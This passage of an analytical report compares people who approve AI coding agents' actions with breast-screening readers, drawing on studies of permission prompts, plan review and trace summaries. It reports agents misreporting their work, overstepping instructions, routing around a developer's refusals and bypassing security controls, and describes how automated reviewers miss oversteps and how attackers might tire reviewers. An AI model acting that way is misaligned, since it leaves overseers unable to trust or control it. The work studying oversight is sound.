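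Timing probably matters too. A plan usually comes before the work starts, when the approach is easy to change, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a job the developer wants finished.

The 39% includes plans rejected for any reason, so it is not a detection rate. Some rejected plans would have done damage and others rested on a misunderstanding of the task, but a person may also reject a sound plan because reading it made them realise they wanted something else. A developer who objected only to matters of taste could reject 39% of plans without catching a dangerous one.

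In the survey by Wu and colleagues, when developers step in while an agent is working, 65% do so because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach is wrong or too complicated. Only 34% mention a risky or destructive command, which suggests that danger is not the main reason. The question covered interventions in general, but people probably reject plans for similar reasons. A gate that catches misunderstandings early saves work, but these errors are different from the ones Anthropic planted in its permission prompts, so the two rejection rates do not measure the same skill.

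Further tests can check a recall, but a rejected plan never runs, so its consequences remain unknown unless somebody works them out or the developer gives a reason. An accepted plan also doesn't prove that the person would have chosen it unprompted. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers randomly assigned which option each professional analyst's agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

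Refusing a command can also be ambiguous, because the developer may object to that one action or to the whole approach, and most prompts record only the refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set.

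### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets the company's agent work longer without interruption. It published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot check whether they were unusually easy for the automated reviewer to catch.

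That reviewer has done less well on other material. In Anthropic's March tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it was not catching danger by blocking nearly everything. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks written to leave unclear how far the user's permission extended. The miss rate on those tasks was considerably higher than 17%, partly because some file edits never went to the reviewer.

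The machine's 89% is therefore best read as a result for clearly dangerous commands. Even if its figure were lower, the human result would be no better, because 910 people approved a command that should have been among the easiest to refuse.

The artificial setting is a more serious objection to the human figure of 13.6%, though the lack of consequences is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The testers had no project of their own to protect, presumably wanted to finish the task, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Developers might take more care with their own files, and 31% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But Yan's participants also had nothing at stake, and they still stopped 60% of the actions that went too far.

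Outside commentary has mostly questioned the automated reviewer. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In March, he had objected that an AI reviewer is inherently unpredictable and said he would rather rely on a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. His doubts are a reason to add other protections, but they do not make human approval any more reliable.

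To address worries about artificial tests, Anthropic analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

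These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. For example, six sessions in every 10,000 might cause serious harm in either mode, and the safety system might flag all six. If it flagged a total of 95 manual sessions per 10,000 but 250 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer and contain more to flag, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in each group, so the margin of error is also unknown.

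Users also choose their permission mode. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where serious harm is more likely whoever checks the commands. Even in manual mode, a person may not see every command, because a broad rule can let a harmful one run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. The production figures therefore compare two ways of running the agent, and the manual one includes the rules people adopt to avoid prompts. The figures are consistent with the experiment but add little to what it shows about a person reading a command.

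Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it warned in its March post that auto mode does not replace careful human review. The study did not test that kind of review, because its testers saw a stream of mostly routine prompts with no indication that one deserved more attention than the rest.

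## People checking the plans and work of AI agents

Anthropic's testers judged one command at a time, in the middle of a job. In three other sets of experiments, people had more time and reviewed an agent's whole plan, a record of the steps it had taken, or its finished code.

### Editing a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks to complete with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent, which used the older language model GPT-3.5, first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

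The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group left everything to the agent, one could edit the plan, one oversaw the execution, and one did both. People who oversaw the execution had to approve each action and could give the agent feedback or choose a different action. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. The table shows how often each group got the right result.

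| Task | Agent's plan | Agent alone | Person oversees execution | Person edits plan | Person does both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
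| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into a single step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it always left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step in two. Even so, only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got the right result.

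Letting people edit the plan made results worse in the alarm task. About 92% of people who could not edit it got the right alarms, compared with 78% of those who could. Editing also lowered the researchers' average quality ratings for all three correct plans. Changing a correct plan is like a false positive in screening, but it can do more damage. Further tests will usually clear a healthy woman who is recalled by mistake, whereas the agent carries out the mistaken edit.

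Averaged over the six tasks, the differences between the groups could be due to chance. People who edited plans reported more mental demand and frustration, and the researchers paid those who did both jobs for an extra ten minutes. The average also depends on the share of plans that are flawed, which was half in this study. Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, so a person editing plans today would probably have fewer flawed plans to fix and more good ones to make worse.

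### Trust in convincing plans

The participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, the published rates imply that 87% of answers about the flawed plans expressed trust, the same as for the correct plans. If distrust counts as a warning, these people had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 87%. That gives a d′ of zero, meaning their answers did not distinguish flawed plans from correct ones.

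This measure is a little too strict, because a flawed plan can still work. The agent paid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite a flaw in the plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The currency exchange is a fairer test. Its plan never worked without an edit, yet 84% of these people trusted it.

He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant found the planning stage hard and mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should, if anything, have made participants more wary.

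Letting people edit the plans lowered their confidence in the planning but did not make their trust more accurate. The 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject may therefore not be the flawed ones.

### Failures that a plan does not show

A careful reader can check a plan for the four kinds of error planted in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026): missing, unnecessary, incorrect and misordered steps. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

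People who approved each action got the right trip about 23% of the time, compared with 5% when the agent ran unsupervised. They therefore caught errors that no review of the plan could have caught, but most still ended up with the wrong trip. More than half of the people who left this task entirely to the agent trusted a wrong result.

Across the whole experiment, about a third of the correct plans led to a wrong result. In nearly all of these cases, the agent either filled in a wrong detail, such as a date, or failed to produce a valid action.

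A larger collection of failures gives a better idea of how much plan review can miss. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had not carried out a task as the user expected. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such reports and sorted them into 23 categories. Their definitions allow a rough grouping by when a person could first notice each failure, though they did not classify the failures this way themselves.

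| When a reviewer could notice | Kinds of failure | Share of reports |
|---|---|---:|
| In the plan | The plan leaves out a goal, changes it or adds needless complexity | 1.8% |
| In the plan, if the agent writes the step down | Ignoring an instruction, doing extra work, wasting resources, taking a drastic action without asking | 33.8% |
| Only during or after execution | Departing from the plan, misreporting what it did, running on without progress, stopping early, not adapting to changes | 42.2% |
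| Depends on the case | Other failures, such as exposing private data or bypassing a security control | 22.2% |

The second row is the most uncertain, because an agent that rewrites unrelated files may have listed this in its plan or may have decided to do it halfway through. The third row includes cases where the user approved a sound plan and the agent then did something else, which make up 11.5% of all reports. Approving a plan doesn't protect against that unless someone or something compares the agent's actions with the plan.

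These shares show how often each kind of failure appeared on Reddit, not how often it happened. A person who spots a bad plan and corrects it has little reason to complain there, so planning failures are probably more common than 1.8% suggests. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the share who had run into each kind of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

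The survey participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Bypassing security controls, acting without permission and misreporting completed actions were among the serious failures they thought they might miss. These are opinions, and the survey did not test whether people actually noticed failures. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had not, but this comparison is biased because people cannot report failures they never noticed.

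A review of finished work can in principle catch failures from every row of the table. But it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a file or sending a message, and the reviewer has much more to read.

### Reading the record of an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. As it works, the agent displays a record of its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

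In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

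Another participant ordered a pizza. According to the agent's record, it had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the record, like an informed second reader who accepts a colleague's report without looking closely at the image in front of them.

Many participants focused on the final result, and some looked into the steps only if that result seemed wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants similarly compared the agent's last screenshot with what they had expected, and went back through the steps only when the two did not match. This is an efficient way to find errors that show in the result, but it fails for the aquarium passes, because a total that includes a guessed price looks like any other total.

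People also don't reliably notice errors as they happen. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 users, many did not notice mistakes by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 31% of software practitioners reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and several of the people they interviewed skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much to read.

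A shorter record might help, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary in their second study. Participants saw a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was right. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

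| Summary | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The researchers tested each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible process easy to see, but it can hide a mistake within a step. For example, "Find the ticket prices, then compare the totals" is a sensible way to answer the aquarium question even if one of the prices is a guess.

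The assumptions worked differently because they showed people choices the agent had made without asking. Participants praised them and sometimes used them to find errors. Participants also liked that the checklist showed what the agent could not find, which the other two summaries left out.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reviewer to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original record. Half the answers were wrong.

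The published averages are detailed enough to work out the number of judgements of each kind.

| | Original record | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
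| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they stopped rejecting right answers, a difference of two judgements. They found errors about 40 seconds faster, but with 13 cases for each display, this could be due to chance.

The change in confidence matters more for an approval gate. With the original record, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have used low confidence to choose which answers to check again. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both, so low confidence would no longer have helped a team find the errors. The data come from only 12 people, and the estimated effect on confidence in wrong answers ranges from almost nothing to very large.

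Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be part of the explanation. The researchers made the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. Reviewers therefore saw the agent's verdict on every requirement before they had formed their own. A checklist that a separate program filled in from the evidence might have a different effect.

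The study probably overestimates how many errors people catch at work. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and many used the browser to redo the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday use. Redoing the task may also have hidden a real difference between the displays, since someone who works out the answer independently needs either display less.

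Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. A person can check a lot this way and have no chance of finding the error.

### Checks that could expose the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined which checks people made. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic tests. In the other two, the code failed the tests and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

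People readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for the hardest task to 9 in 12 for the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

The easiest task was a program that adds up what a gym member owes. The agent's code ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the member should owe nothing but the program would still calculate the full amount. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

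The researchers traced how far each person got with each silent defect:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and fixed it | 26 |
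| Fixed it by inspecting and editing the code directly | 2 |

People went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so a complete failure to check explains few of the misses. Most came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence that could reveal it, and in two of the 36 where they did not.

Some of that gap reflects skill, because a good programmer is more likely both to think of the right test and to understand the result. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Giving a beginner the right test would probably help, but by less than the full gap. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

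Asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for counted as a generic check. An agent that overlooked refunds when writing the code may well overlook them again when reviewing it.

### Confidence without detection

People rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not. At an approval gate, reviewers' confidence ratings would therefore have given almost no indication of whether a defect remained.

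People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point more thorough for the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough were not necessarily more careful than others.

People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so we can't tell from these figures how much longer they spent looking. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures attention by counting keystrokes could therefore classify the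 most careful reviewers as idle.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions were wrong. In the next three, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first three. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they more often produced evidence that could reveal the defect (57% of cases, up from 42%), and more of them recognised what it meant. Their confidence barely changed. The feedback may have taught them what kind of test to try, but every participant received it, so they may instead have improved with practice.

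A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, people fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct piece of code came between them, people fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 cases come from six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If a single success restores people's trust, somebody who supervises a mostly reliable agent will be less careful nearly all the time.

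## How a person approving agent actions differs from a screening reader

Like people approving agent actions, screening readers spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. Yet blinded Dutch second readers caught a far larger share of their colleagues' misses than Anthropic's testers caught of the automated reviewer's misses. The people, the errors and the jobs all differed. Most of the differences between the jobs make the approver's task harder, though a few make it easier.

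### A colleague's "normal" and a machine's

A first reader clears some cases and flags others, but an agent's approval request always proposes going ahead, so the approver always starts from the equivalent of an all-clear. The evidence conflicts on how an all-clear affects the second person. In the English records, second readers added just as many recalls when they knew that a colleague had passed the mammogram as when they didn't. In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers caught far fewer of the cancers that an AI had left unmarked.

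In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, three Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, then read them again at least six weeks later with AI scores and marks in view. The second time, they withdrew 168 suspicions, 57 of them about women who had cancer, and added six. They gave up 39% of their weakest suspicions but fewer than 5% of the stronger ones. An approver with a vague doubt about a command might likewise allow it after reading the agent's explanation, but one who is certain it is dangerous would probably refuse it anyway.

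The English records and the eye-tracking experiment may conflict because of how often people see an all-clear. Readers in English screening routinely see a colleague's pass, whereas the AI in the experiment left only a third of the mammograms unmarked. An agent proposes to proceed every time, so the approver can't tell from the proposal alone which commands are dangerous. The English records may therefore be the better guide for a prompt that shows only the command. They also come from routine screening, though not from a randomised comparison.

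The experiments are probably the better guide to other gates. An agent gives a different explanation for each command, making the case for running it. When an automated reviewer blocks some commands, its approval of the rest becomes more reassuring, much as an unmarked mammogram is more reassuring when an AI marks others. English second readers had to search every mammogram themselves, whatever their colleague had decided. Their results suggest that an all-clear need not lower detection when the second person does the full work anyway, but approvers aren't required to do it.

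### What the approver can see

A second reader sees the same images as the first, but an approver often sees only a command and the agent's account of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in either one. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder and, an hour later, asks to publish that folder. The request looks harmless to an approver who has forgotten that the list is there.

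The agent's account may also be wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the logs of 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by falsely saying that tests had passed or an upload had succeeded. This figure excludes false reports that developers didn't notice.

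Unlike screening readers, approvers may face someone who is trying to fool them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker can choose the wording that a tired person is most likely to approve.

On the other hand, the approver knows what the job is for, which should help them catch the most common mistakes if the approval prompt shows enough information. In the coding sessions, the agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 27%, with some episodes involving both. An approver can also open a file or ask a question before deciding, while a screening reader who wants more evidence has to recall the woman.

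### How often there is anything to find

Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the English trial of reading order. The rate of harmful agent actions is mostly unknown, and it depends on the agent, the task and what counts as harm.

The coding sessions give a rough idea of how often agent actions do damage. Tang and colleagues counted 1,361 episodes of damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and 11 of damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of unsaved work. That is about one episode for every 15 sessions, and one hard-to-reverse episode for every 1,900. An earlier study that they cite recorded about 59 agent actions per session. If that average held in all the sessions, roughly one action in 900 did damage that a developer noticed, and one in 110,000 did damage that was hard to reverse.

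These rates could be far off in either direction. They leave out damage nobody noticed and harmful actions a developer refused, but include faulty code that no permission prompt would have exposed. The language model's classifications of the episodes by severity matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

An approver's refusals could be wrong much more often than a screening reader's recalls, because harmful actions may be much rarer than cancers. More than one in five recalls by blinded English readers and their arbiters found cancer. For an approver with the same sensitivity and specificity, one refusal in 34 would be correct if one action in 900 were harmful, and one in 4,200 would be correct if one action in 110,000 were harmful.

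### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the novices who searched baggage images did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the 2005 experiment that made it widely known, volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for road hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

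In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked whether people fail to see rare targets or see them and press the wrong key. Twenty volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal clinical work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session. The Swedish study allows a similar comparison, because its 758 mammograms came from routine screening and the researchers had the original decisions.

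The table compares these results. Half the images contained a target in the "common" condition.

| | Missed, rare | Missed, common | False alarms, rare | False alarms, common |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 31% | 10% | 0.06% | 0.70% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 10% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.80% |
| Evans and colleagues | 30% | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* | 39% | 19% | 2% | 33% |

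When volunteers were allowed to correct their answers, the remaining difference in misses could be due to chance. Many volunteers had therefore seen the tool but answered too fast. Fleck and Mitroff doubt this happens in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

The clinical results are harder to interpret because the two conditions differed in more than the share of cancers. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. In the Swedish comparison, the original readers also had information about symptoms and past biopsies that the later readers lacked. The original readers were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts (a d′ of about 2.4, against 1.3), yet they missed twice as many cancers. A stricter threshold for flagging a case in routine screening would explain that.

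In the American clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Their false alarm rate implies that a stricter threshold alone would have made them miss about 17%. They may also have searched less thoroughly, though 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

Other studies suggest that rarity does not make readers miss more. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory. An earlier experiment by Gur's team found that rarity had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but its measure of accuracy does not depend on the threshold. Evans and colleagues note that a later analysis of the same data found the shift in confidence that a stricter threshold would produce. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss rare targets more often, possibly because the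 task was easy.

Expecting fewer abnormalities can by itself shorten a reader's search. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* re-analyses two studies by Reed and colleagues in which experienced radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told to expect nine abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when told to expect 22.

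When cancer is rare, radiologists probably become stricter about what they call suspicious and read faster, but the effect on their ability to recognise cancer remains unsettled. People approving agent actions may be more vulnerable to answering too fast, because a permission prompt takes only one keystroke. A developer who notices the mistake a second later may find that the command has already run.

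### Training and feedback

English screening readers are formally trained and accredited, and must read at least 5,000 cases a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that they also take an annual test on a set of mammograms, compare their results with their peers' and work in the clinics where recalled women have further tests. Their centres review interval cancers every month. A developer who approves an agent's commands usually has none of this, and is often in the middle of other work. The developer also wants the job finished, whereas a radiologist gains little from passing a particular mammogram.

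Feedback does not always make people catch more. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had volunteers look for a letter T among Ls. Volunteers told after each answer whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. Those without feedback did not miss significantly more, but they raised more false alarms. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of blood samples, both experts and novices adjusted their thresholds to the share of abnormal cells only when they received feedback. *Hip fracture or not?* found that when fractures were rare, experts became stricter about reporting them, while novices became more willing to report them.

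Anthropic's testers approved nearly everything, although this evidence suggests that untrained approvers who never learn the outcome should become too suspicious. One possible reason is that approvers get one-sided feedback. Every harmless command they approve moves the job forward at once, while the damage from a harmful one may stay hidden for weeks. They would then learn to approve from hundreds of small successes. Screening readers get the same long run of normal cases, but in monthly reviews they also see the cancers that appeared after a normal result.

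### What a false alarm costs

An approver who refuses a harmless command mostly causes delay, which usually does less harm than a false alarm in screening. When Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published their trial in 2016, false alarms led to further tests for 3.3% of the women in each British screening round, or about 69,700 a year. These false alarms worried the women and made extra work for the clinics.

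Asking people to approve too many harmless commands makes them worse at reviewing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary guards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. By the 300th request, the second guard's reviewer is approving without reading, so a dangerous action late in the day gets through. In screening, lowering the threshold for recalling patients means more false alarms but fewer misses, whereas asking more often at an approval gate can increase both false alarms and misses.

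Some users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. All the reports involved damage, so they don't show how much safer prompts would have made those users.

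The harm from a miss varies more for agents than for screening. Developers could easily reverse more than 99% of the damage in the coding sessions, but nine of the 11 serious cases affected the wider project or systems outside it, where repairs are harder. If readers miss a woman's cancer, they may find it at her next screening, though the delay can be dangerous. An approver who lets an agent delete data has no later chance to stop the deletion.

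### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that working with agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. If so, training and better prompts might not be enough. The paper starts from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Someone overseeing an agent must know the task well, keep track of a long plan and stay alert for rare mistakes. But the agent takes over the work that kept those skills fresh, and the stream of approvals wears down attention.

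Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired people approve plans that read smoothly. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who approve agent actions will lose skill, but much of their evidence comes from related subjects, such as skill loss after automation, essay writing with chatbots and developers' accounts of boredom. Screening gives some reason to doubt this worry, because readers check thousands of mostly normal mammograms a year and remain good at it. However, every mammogram they read is practice at finding cancer. A developer who approves commands without writing any gets much less practice, so the screening evidence doesn't rule out a loss of skill.

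One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

People who click through routine prompts may be moving their attention to where it is more useful. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. It concludes that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". Claude Code users likewise reject far more plans than commands. Salerno and colleagues found that some practitioners set limits in advance, some watch the agent work and some check the result, with more oversight when the task matters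 more. Clicking through routine prompts could then be a sensible way to save attention, like the Swedish trial's decision to assign a second reader only to the women with the highest risk scores.

This is a good answer to the claim that people stop overseeing agents, but it does not show that they catch the errors that matter. People can interrupt an agent only over something they have noticed, and they usually step in because the work is going in the wrong direction, not because it is dangerous. Salerno and colleagues also found that trust and time pressure affect how closely people watch, so attention does not depend only on risk. The remaining errors may be getting harder to notice. In the coding sessions, developers' objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of those objections were about false reports by the agent.

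To settle the dispute, researchers would have to follow the same people for months as they work with agents, and plant dangerous actions among the real ones. They would need to count a catch whether the person refused a prompt, rejected a plan or interrupted the agent. If experienced users stopped as many of the planted actions as they had at the start, their reflexive approvals would matter much less than Mitchell and colleagues fear.

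## Designing an approval step that catches errors

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent will copy 200,000 records, convert the phone numbers to a new format, switch the website to the new server and delete the old database. Most of these steps are easy to redo, but deleting the old database too early could destroy records permanently. The example is realistic, since Anthropic's log of agents that overstepped their instructions includes attempts to run migrations on a live database.

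Some parts of a gate for this job have better support than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Send few decisions to people | Partly tested on agents. Automated review cuts prompts, but fewer prompts may not make people more careful |
| Write down the limits before seeing the plan | Untested. General rules written in advance did badly in one experiment |
| Show targets, changes and reversibility before the agent's argument | Exact details and history tested on agents. Reversibility and the order untested |
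| Add a blinded second approver for irreversible actions | Inferred from screening |
| Choose the disagreement rule by the cost of each error | Inferred from screening |
| Measure the gate with planted cases | Tested on agents once. Routine use comes from other inspection work |

### Send few decisions to people

The migration may take hundreds of commands, and anyone who has to approve them all will probably stop reading them. The shop can let the agent rehearse on a copy of the database without approval. Fixed rules can block actions that nobody should approve during this job, such as sending customer records to an outside address, and an automated reviewer can judge most of the rest. A person then has to approve only the plan, the switch to the new server and the deletion of the old database.

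Some companies already divide decisions this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

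The automated reviewer's tuning affects how many decisions reach a person. The version Anthropic described in March had two stages. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real oversteps. A slower check then reviewed everything the filter had blocked, which cut false stops to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over 10,000 ordinary actions, that means 40 false stops instead of 850, a worthwhile reduction for routine commands. For the few commands that could destroy customer records, the shop could skip the slower check and send everything the filter blocks to a person.

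Showing approvers fewer prompts gives them more time for each decision, but it is not enough on its own. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts were no stricter than people who saw 18, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The rest of the gate has to be designed to help approvers use the extra time well.

### Write the limits before seeing the plan

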